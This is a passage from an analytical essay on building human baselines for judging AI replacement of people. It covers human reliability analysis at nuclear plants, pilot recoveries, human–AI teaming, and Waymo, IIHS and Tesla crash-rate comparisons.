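| Crews' chances of correcting their own mistakes | Included | Left out, to be cautious |
| What trainers' comments implied about the hardest task | Experience would help the crews | Training was inadequate |
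| How to rate a misleading water-flow reading in SPAR-H | As complexity, with a multiplier of up to 5 | As a display problem, with a multiplier of up to 50 |

Time estimates could matter even more. The crews had roughly seven to nine minutes to protect the pump seals. With one of the methods, the calculated error probability changed between 1% and 100% depending on whether the analyst chose a 7-minute or a 9-minute timeframe. Nobody can predict a crew's speed in a confusing emergency to within two minutes, so the method could produce almost any error probability for this task.

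Agreement between teams was sometimes accidental. The two ASEP teams gave broadly similar totals, but for starting bleed and feed, one attributed almost all the risk to carrying out the action, while the other gave diagnosis a larger share. If an AI system were to take over only the diagnosis, the correct human baseline would be the diagnosis part of the estimate, for which the two teams gave very different numbers.

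Studying the scenarios more carefully did not guarantee better error estimates either. One SPAR-H team mapped out in detail how the crews might succeed or fail, and found more of the real difficulties than the other SPAR-H team. But its final error probabilities were nearly the same for hard and easy actions. Forester and colleagues think the team could have caught the problem by checking whether its numbers made sense together.

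### Whether ranking is enough

Defenders of HRA can reply that these studies use the wrong standard, since Swain designed his procedure to find and fix weak points. The NRC notes that many applications only require knowing which failures are more likely than others. It also regards the failings it found as a lack of robustness, which better guidance could reduce, and not as evidence that the methods are invalid overall.

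The case for human reliability analysis is strongest when it is used to find weak points. In some methods, such as ATHEANA in the United States and MERMOS in France, analysts describe specific ways in which a crew could go wrong. Teams using these methods often foresaw the problems that crews had. Their probability estimates were no more reliable than those from simpler methods, but a plant could still use the descriptions to rewrite a confusing procedure or add an alarm.

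The evidence is mixed on whether the predictions ranked actions correctly by difficulty. When the researchers pooled all the predictions for the first accident, the four hardest actions were in the right order. In the US study, most teams' predicted error rates also fell as the actions became easier. But individual teams at Halden often got the order wrong, and some gave nearly the same probability to actions that most crews failed and actions that no crew failed. For the second accident, teams tended to rate the later chance to start bleed and feed as riskier than the first, although crews found the later one easier. Forester and colleagues point out that a wrong ranking can lead a plant to spend its effort on the wrong improvements.

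A perfect ranking could help identify where to try an AI system first, but it would still not be enough to decide whether to replace the crew. That decision also depends on whether the system would fail less often than the crew, which a ranking would not show.

### Comparing an AI system with one HRA figure

Suppose an AI system fails to isolate the leaking generator in 10% of runs of the complex version. That is five times the 2% failure rate predicted for crews, but one-fifth of the 50% rate at which crews actually failed. A regulator who had only the prediction might reject a system that was much better than the operators in this emergency.

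Overestimating how often crews fail can make an AI system look safer than it is by comparison. At the later chance to start bleed and feed, the predicted error probability was 31%, but none of the seven crews failed, and the 90% range for their true error rate ends at about 23%. An AI system that failed a quarter of the time would look safer than a crew if it were compared with the prediction, but it would probably fail more often than the real crews.

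A single figure also leaves room for selective reporting. With predictions spread over a factor of 100, a company could choose one that makes its system look good without altering any calculation. Regulators could guard against this by having several teams estimate the human error probability separately, before any of them sees the AI system's results, and by publishing every estimate. If the estimates ran from 0.5% to 20%, an AI failure rate of 3% would not show whether the system was more reliable than people, but a rate of 0.01% would be well below every estimate. Several teams can still make the same mistake, as many did about the hardest actions at Halden.

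Where crews fail often, a direct test is better than any of these calculations. The AI system and a fully staffed crew can face the same accidents in the same simulator, with the same information and time limits. For actions that crews almost always get right, a few dozen runs are too few to measure the human error rate. Regulators would then have to rely on calculated probabilities, which the Halden experiments could neither confirm nor refute for such rare errors.

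## Counting the failures that people catch and correct

A human baseline needs to include more than an error rate, because people also correct their own mistakes, notice their colleagues' mistakes and cope with faulty equipment. If an AI system replaces them and does less of this, the risk goes up. For example, a worker who makes an error in 2% of tasks but corrects 95% of those errors leaves 0.1% of tasks wrong. A worker who makes an error in 1% of tasks but corrects only half of those errors leaves 0.5% wrong, five times as many.

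The Halden crews who lost the water supply to their steam generators show how much recovery can matter. In the complex version of the scenario, seven of the ten crews started bleed and feed 4 to 24 minutes too late to prevent dryout, but all seven acted before core damage, one with about a minute to spare. The failure rate was 70% for preventing dryout and zero for preventing core damage, although ten crews are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

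An AI system that started bleed and feed on time in 60% of runs and never started it in the rest would beat the crews at the first deadline, with a failure rate of 40% compared with 70% for the crews. But it would also let the core overheat in 40% of runs, far more often than the crews did.

The crews recovered partly because their situation changed. Before the generators dried out, the readings from the two stuck gauges looked plausible. Afterward, the displays showed flat lines at different levels, a much clearer sign that instruments had failed. Some crews had also been busy restoring water by another route, until the simulation shut off the pump they were using.

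Most of the analysts had predicted worse results because of their dependence formulas. The NRC concluded that analysts should weigh the effect of an earlier failure against new information that reaches the crew. It advised them to study how the emergency develops instead of relying on fixed features, such as whether the same people are using the same procedure.

Recovery also takes time, so a recovery rate applies only to a particular time limit. If the crews had had 10 minutes after dryout instead of 25, three of the seven would have been too late.

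### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Airlines have unusually good data on how often crews deal with problems, because trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of industry and government experts that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), analyzed these observations. It found that equipment malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew first planned.

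A team at NASA used the 20% figure in a thought exercise, published by the pilots' union ALPA in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). Worldwide, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. The team calculated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributes. The article does not show every step, but the result follows if human error plays a part in 80% of accidents:

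629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

This number is easy to misread, because the team counted every malfunction that a crew managed as an intervention that kept the flight safe. Many of those flights would probably have landed safely if the pilots had done nothing about the fault. A more useful figure would be the number of accidents that pilots prevent for each one they contribute to:

accidents prevented = 157,000 × share of malfunctions that would otherwise have caused an accident

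If that share is 1 in 1,000, pilots prevent 157 accidents for each one they contribute to. If it is 1 in a million, they prevent 0.16. Counting malfunctions alone, pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if the share is above 1 in 157,000, which seems likely, but the article gives no estimate. When deciding whether to replace pilots with an AI system, the relevant share is smaller, because it includes only the faults that a crew would handle and the AI system would not.

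Some rescues are easy to identify. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height as it approached London. No crew had faced this situation before, but the pilots kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines this and 13 other accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. It reports that pilots adapted standard procedures to the circumstances and solved new problems by trial and error.

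These cases show what pilots can do but not how often they succeed, because the researchers picked them for their good outcomes. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) also included two crashes that the crews could not prevent, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. They concluded that experience helps crews manage malfunctions and that time pressure makes malfunctions harder to manage. Five accidents are too few to calculate a success rate, and the FAA had chosen them as instructive examples.

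### Recording what goes right

Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some companies have used such figures to argue for removing pilots, much as others used the 94% figure for road crashes. Uber, for example, argued in its plans for air taxis that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that nobody can predict the safety of an autonomous system without knowing how people keep the present one safe, and they call any estimate made without that knowledge "incomplete and inherently suspect".

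The NASA researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 air traffic controllers about how they deal with the unexpected. Ten of the controllers said they adapted to keep things running safely at least once in every working session, and a shift has several sessions. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used them to describe what went well, and they said adapting was "what they get paid to do".

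The reporting forms also discourage people from recording the failures they catch and correct. NASA's incident reporting system had 14 categories for the type of problem, 17 for its main cause and 16 for contributing causes, but only four for what the controller did about it.

Flight recorder data can show some of the problems that crews catch and correct. Holbrook and colleagues took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet while approaching to land and 500 that were not. They trained a machine learning model on 60 measurements from each flight to estimate, moment by moment, the chance that the aircraft would be too fast at 1,000 feet. Then they searched the flights that were not too fast for times when this estimate rose and then fell. On one flight, it fell after the crew selected a lower speed, and on another, after the pilot slowed the descent.

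This approach could eventually produce a recovery rate, which is the number of dangerous situations corrected divided by the number that arose. The sample can't provide one yet because half of its flights ended in excessive speed, a far larger share than normal. The researchers would have to weight the two groups of flights by how common each is in normal operations. The model may also raise false alarms, and a recorder doesn't show whether the pilot saw a problem coming or followed routine.

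Pilots can explain their reasons but may not remember routine successes. For a simulator study of how crews manage bad weather, *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) therefore describes a method in which pilots talk through a flight afterward with cues to prompt their memory.

Other data show how far everyday work departs from written plans. Pilots must test the rudder and other control surfaces before takeoff, but they choose when. On 980 departures from Barcelona, pilots did about half of the tests at the turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, where they can probably judge how soon they will take off. An earlier study, which Holbrook and colleagues cite, found that only 12.4% of more than 10 million arrivals fully followed the published path and altitudes. Some of the deviations may have been careless and others sensible responses to storms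 or traffic. Until researchers can tell them apart, an AI system that always follows the published path may look more reliable than pilots while failing to make the sensible deviations that pilots make.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support for doing them. The operator must also watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. But skills deteriorate without use, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument and points out that people who lack the skill to do a job cannot easily tell when a machine is doing it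 badly.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the benefit of replacing people with AI. Staff handle 10,000 cases, 9,900 of them easy and 100 hard. They make errors on 0.1% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, or about 20 errors in all. An AI system then takes over the easy cases and makes half as many errors on them as the staff did.

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
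|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AI handles easy cases, staff keep their skills | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| AI handles easy cases, staff errors on hard ones double | 5 | 20 | 25 |

In the last row, the AI is twice as accurate as the people it replaced, but the service as a whole has become more dangerous. A company that measures the human baseline after the change could also misread the result. The staff's overall error rate rises from 0.2% to at least 10% only because they no longer see easy cases, but the company could take this as evidence that the AI should handle the remaining cases too.

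Some evidence suggests that pilots' skills erode. A US government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites an FAA estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. It warns that pilots who usually rely on automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they switch to manual flying. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cited a 1995 study that found differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, especially in abnormal situations. Almost every group the panel interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually measure these skills, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

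Companies sometimes respond to these worries by keeping remote staff who can help the AI system when it gets into trouble. Their contribution depends on three things going right:

chance of rescue = chance the problem reaches a person × chance she is free × chance she responds correctly in time

Suppose one person looks after ten systems, each of which needs her attention 5% of the time. When a problem arises in one, there is a 37% chance that she is already needed by at least one of the other nine (1 − 0.95⁹). If 90% of problems reach her and she handles 90% of those correctly when free, she will correct about 51% of all problems immediately (0.90 × 0.63 × 0.90). If on-site staff used to catch 90% of the same problems, the share that nobody catches in time has risen from 10% to 49%.

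Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the systems run into trouble independently. A storm or a power cut could make all ten call at the same time. A remote worker may also have less information. Chandra and colleagues note that pilots recognize some malfunctions by vibration, noise or smell. Someone in a distant control room would miss these cues unless sensors transmitted them.

### When people and AI miss the same hazards

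An AI system that is too unreliable to replace people may still be useful as a second check. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety. The developers of a test called LabSafety Bench had concluded that AI models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that what matters is how often a person and the AI both miss the same hazard. If the person misses 20% and the AI misses 40%, he calculates:

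0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

The pair would miss 8% of hazards, less than half as many as the person alone. If the same AI replaced the person, the laboratory would miss 40%, twice as many as with the person alone.

But as with two human checkers, multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent. Otherwise, the second number has to be the AI's miss rate on the hazards the person has already missed.

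| Share of the person's missed hazards that the AI also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% (independent) | 8% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the AI adds nothing, although its accuracy is the same as in the other rows. Overlap is likely when some hazards are harder to spot than others. Say that 80 of 100 hazards are obvious and 20 are subtle, like a build-up of static electricity. The person misses 4 of the obvious hazards and 16 of the subtle ones, and the AI misses 20 of the obvious ones and all the subtle ones. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 40%. Even if their misses among the obvious hazards are independent, about 17 of the 100 hazards will get past both of them, because the AI finds none of the 16 subtle ones that the person misses.

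The AI can also change how the person works. If she checks less carefully because she expects the AI to catch what she misses, and her own miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, the pair misses 20% (0.50 × 0.40), the same share she missed alone. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's warnings, and he calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. But his projections assume that the errors are independent, and he leaves out false alarms, which could lead people to ignore the system.

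### Whether combined teams beat their better member

In experiments, combinations of people and AI do less well than the multiplication suggests. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, which include most safety tasks. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

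A team can do worse than its better member and still do better than the person alone, so this result doesn't show that AI assistance is useless. But it weakens the assumption that keeping a person involved always makes a good AI system safer, since the person may overrule the system when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved so much since then that people are less often the better member. However, most of the experiments didn't study rare emergencies, where a person's ability to improvise may matter most.

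The outcome may also depend on whether people get a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the studies in this analysis to examine the role of feedback. A worker who never finds out whether she was right to overrule the AI has little chance to improve.

A study of radiologists, which one of the researchers discussed in an interview with MIT IDE, helps explain why teams of people and AI disappoint. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not raise their average accuracy. The assessments made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that they and the AI were often using the same information. In effect,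 they treated its opinion as independent of their own, as Radpour's calculation does.

A better rule for combining the two opinions would help, but no rule works everywhere. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg studied people and AI systems that give calibrated probabilities, so events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate participant, unless it essentially always defers to the same participant.

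For example, a person and an AI might each rate 100 situations as having either an 80% or a 30% chance of being dangerous.

| Ratings | Situations | Actually dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Both say 30% | 40 | 15 |
| One says 80%, the other 30% | 20 (10 each way) | 0 |

Both members of the pair are calibrated, and each is right 75 times when working alone. The natural rule of following whoever is more confident makes the pair right only 65 times, because in all 20 disagreements the member who is 80% sure of danger is wrong and the one who is 70% sure of safety is right. Treating every disagreement as safe would raise this to 85. Evaluators can't learn that from the members' separate accuracy figures, so they have to record both opinions on the same cases.

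### Counting rescues and new accidents together

People who favor automation reasonably object that human intervention causes accidents as well as preventing them. Investigators identified a manual handling error in over 60% of the accident reports that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed. In one fatal accident, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet had used the wrong autopilot setting to climb to 41,000 feet, which left the aircraft dangerously slow.

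Counting every aborted landing as a rescue would overstate what the pilots achieved, because aborting a landing carries risks too. When an aircraft is badly lined up or at the wrong speed for landing, crews are usually advised to break off and try again. They did so in only 3% of such approaches, and 98% of those aborted landings exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the wing flaps. By contrast, 87% of the poor approaches ended in a landing within all limits.

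A fair comparison must therefore count both the accidents each decision-maker starts and the dangerous faults each fails to correct. The table uses invented numbers for 10 million flights, 100 of which develop a fault that will destroy the aircraft unless the decision-maker responds correctly.

| | Crew | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents it starts, including through needless intervention | 3 | 1 |
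| Dangerous faults it corrects | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Dangerous faults it fails to correct | 2 | 10 |
| Total accidents | 5 | 11 |

The AI starts a third as many accidents as the crew, but the total number of accidents more than doubles. To match the crew, the AI would have to correct 96 of the 100 faults. Accident reports would show the crew's five accidents, each involving human error, but not the 98 faults the crew corrected. Someone who looked only at those reports might expect automation to prevent nearly all of the accidents.

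Each row needs its own evidence. Accident investigations can help with the first row, as long as the investigators allow for hindsight bias. Maintenance records and cockpit observers can show how often faults arise. Researchers can give crews and the AI system the same faults in a simulator to measure how many each corrects. They should include flights where nothing is wrong, or where the automation is already acting correctly, so that needless intervention counts as a failure.

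People and machines often both contribute to a rescue. When a US Airways captain ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, the aircraft's automatic stall protection also helped. The first column should therefore describe the crew with its present automation. If an airline plans to keep a remote pilot after replacing the crew with AI, the second column should describe the AI system and that pilot together, including times when the pilot is busy with another aircraft.

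## Driving: matching human crash records to automated vehicles

Driving has more data on both human and AI performance than any other task in which AI has replaced people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and people drive billions of miles a year in the same cities. But companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, while most records of human crashes come from the police. Researchers have to correct for several differences between the two sets of records, and some of these corrections change the result more than chance could.

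### Which events count as crashes

From 2021, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury. *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that the police threshold for property damage is much higher, at $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. One company report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by 1 mph or more.

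Nobody knows how often human drivers have contacts this minor. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, used two human baselines for San Francisco. Police records, corrected for unreported crashes, gave 10.49 crashed vehicles per million miles. A study that recorded ride-hailing cars with cameras and sensors gave 64.9. An automated fleet with 30 crashes per million miles would appear to have nearly three times the human crash rate by the first baseline and less than half of it by the second. The researchers called their comparison of minor crashes inconclusive.

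Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both kinds of record identify fairly well.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row compares about 3 Waymo crashes with 58 expected from human drivers. The gap is far too large to be chance, but with so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

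Even "injury" needs a definition, because some company reports mention an injury of unknown severity. Waymo (2025) began reading the case materials and counting these cases as injury crashes, which can only raise its own injury crash total.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting crashes closer to the one police use, and Waymo (2025) had to adapt its method. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, so the table's outcomes are largely unaffected. But the total number of reported crashes will drop after that date even if the cars drive no better.

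### Human crashes that never reach the police

Many drivers settle a minor crash between themselves. If researchers know what share goes unreported, they can estimate the real number:

real crashes = police-reported crashes ÷ (1 − unreported share)

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its human baseline would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Sampling error matters less, because with about 183 Waymo injury crashes it gives a range of roughly 79% to 85% around the 82% estimate.

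The correction matters more in cities where Waymo's lead is smaller.

| City | Waymo | Human baseline, corrected | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

The 32% comes from a NHTSA report, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). It rests partly on interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had experienced a crash in the previous year. The researchers later raised the estimate to include injured passengers whom the interviews had missed. Reporting habits may have changed since 2010 and may differ between cities, as Waymo acknowledges. But unreported crashes can only add to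 the human total. The last column of the table therefore shows what would remain if people reported every injury crash.

Waymo's safety page gives two figures for the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Blincoe and colleagues estimate 59.7%, so 69.7% is probably a typing error. None of Waymo's main results depends on the higher figure, but using it would change an estimate, because each police-reported crash represents about 2.5 actual crashes at 59.7% and 3.3 at 69.7%.

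The 59.7% figure is uncertain. In the household interviews, people said they had not reported 35.8% of the vehicles damaged in crashes without injury. The researchers settled on the much higher figure because insurance records showed far more claims than either the interviews or the police data implied. Police also decline to write up some crashes that drivers report.

Counts of serious injuries need little correction for underreporting. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 34% of minor injuries go unreported, compared with 6% of serious injuries and none of the most severe. Waymo applies no correction to its figures for serious injuries or airbag crashes. It thinks people probably underreport airbag crashes too, but there is no estimate of how many go unreported.

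### Crashed vehicles, not crashes

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles crashes as often as each of them does, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles makes it look twice as dangerous.

Official summaries usually count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, which makes this mistake easy to make. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate would lower the human baseline by 44%. If injury crashes involve the same average number of vehicles, the same mistake would shrink Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to 68%.

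Waymo also leaves out reports in which its car was legally parked or made no contact with anything, because police data do not count such cars as crashed vehicles. If a robotaxi braked for no reason and caused two cars behind it to hit each other, the comparison would leave it out, as it would a human driver who did the same.

### The same roads and places

Crash rates vary widely by location. In the 2022 data that Kusano and colleagues used, police recorded 1.21 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles nationally and 3.98 in San Francisco. An automated car that matched San Francisco's drivers would look more than three times as dangerous as the average American driver.

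Waymo takes its human data from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It then weights the baseline by where its cars drive within each county. Suppose people in a county do 90% of their driving in quiet suburbs, with 2 injury crashes per million miles, and 10% downtown, with 8. The county average is 2.6. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with 5, the average of 2 and 8. If the fleet has 4 injury crashes per million miles, it has 20% fewer than people driving in the same places, but comparing it with the county average would make it look 54% more dangerous.

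People crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hour because it has human mileage only as an annual average. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the human baseline is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence of how it would compare with people in winter weather.

### How IIHS filtered the reports

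To account for unreported human crashes, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed minor incidents from the companies' reports rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. They read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the vehicle.

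| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports to NHTSA | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo car with no human driver | 64 |

Duplicates arise because companies update their reports and because two companies may have to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed reports on every incident involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned.

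Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same areas and years, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
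| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

For Austin, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, which is what the unrounded rates produce. Neither figure is reliable with only two crashes, since the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

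The overall human rate weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate to about 3.84 and the reduction to 67%, so the choice of weights hardly matters.

The reasonable-person test affects the result far more. Without it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' judgment that people would not have reported 308 of those crashes. Waymo would be only as safe as human drivers if that judgment were wrong in about 139 of the 308 cases.

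An error that large seems unlikely. Teoh and colleagues found that NHTSA's records mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had rated not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. If 16% of the 308 excluded crashes were counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate. Leaving out the "maybe" cases would put it 88% below.

The companies write the descriptions, however, and may leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. The model classified 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every crash with an airbag deployment in NHTSA's data. Jang's model also tended to repeat the company's account of who hit whom. In 26 crashes where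 the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle only 7 times.

Jang could check one of the IIHS results without using the descriptions. In a two-car rear-end crash, one driver strikes the other, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. According to the recorded points of contact, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck. IIHS counted 2 crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle and 13 in which it was struck, a similar ratio of 0.15.

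Towing is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment. Companies tow any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

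### Empty cars

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Seven more crashes had an unknown level of injury. If people were hurt in all seven, the reduction would still be about 72%.

Some of this reduction comes from empty cars rather than better driving. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang compared driverless and human crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of the driverless ones in which the automated car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about two-fifths of the gap between 66% and 28%.

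Exposing fewer people to crashes benefits the public, though extra traffic from robotaxis could offset this, and it isn't evidence that the AI drives better. Airbag deployments are more useful for judging the AI's driving, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes also needs no correction for unreported crashes, which makes it the most convincing of Waymo's main results.

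### Two answers for San Francisco

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes. Most of the difference disappears when both measure the same outcome.

| San Francisco comparison | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, 2022–2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
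| Waymo, injury crashes through June 2026, uncorrected | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Waymo, injury crashes through June 2026, corrected | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The two human rates for injury crashes, 1.27 and 6.71, still differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for the step from 4.56 to 6.71. Most of the remaining gap comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco. For 2022, Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.39 injury crashes per million miles in the urban area, and Kusano and colleagues found 3.98 in San Francisco County. Waymo also weighted the human baseline toward the streets its cars use most, which probably raises it further.

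Waymo's rate also differs between the two analyses. IIHS counted only the 5 injury crashes that a person would probably have reported, while Waymo counts every alleged injury and has since driven five times as far in the area. Because IIHS counted so few crashes, the true reduction in its comparison could be anywhere from about 43% to 92%.

The 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage. Injuries occurred in 53% of the human crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix. A smaller share of minor crashes probably ends in a police report in San Francisco, since people there are unlikely to crash so much more violently than people in Phoenix. If so, the human rate of 2.40 is too low, because the reasonable-person test assumes that people everywhere report the same kinds of crash.

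The human mileage is doubtful too. The official total for the San Francisco area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, possibly because of an error. If the total had stayed level, Waymo's reduction for 2024 would have been 46% instead of 31%.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla makes much larger claims with much less published data. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026), the company has said its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is ten times safer than people. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from analyst Brad Munchen's critical newsletter Motorhead, cites a later claim of nine times fewer major collisions.

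In private cars, a person has to supervise FSD and take over when necessary, so the crash rate describes the driver and the software together. The human baseline also has to match the mix of roads. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If people had 1 major crash per million miles on highways and 4 elsewhere, that shift alone would raise the human baseline from 2.08 to 2.26 major crashes per million miles, or by 9%. A worsening crash rate for FSD could therefore partly reflect harder roads, which we would miss if we compared it with a fixed baseline.

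Tesla also runs robotaxis, and in January 2026 it began removing the employees who monitored them from inside the car. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's July statement that these cars had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla's reports to NHTSA include six driverless crashes in May and June, so the company must not have counted those as notable. The distance was also too short to prove much. At Waymo's human baseline for Austin, one of the cities where Tesla operates, people would have had about 1.2 injury crashes on average over 380,000 miles, with a 29% chance of having none.

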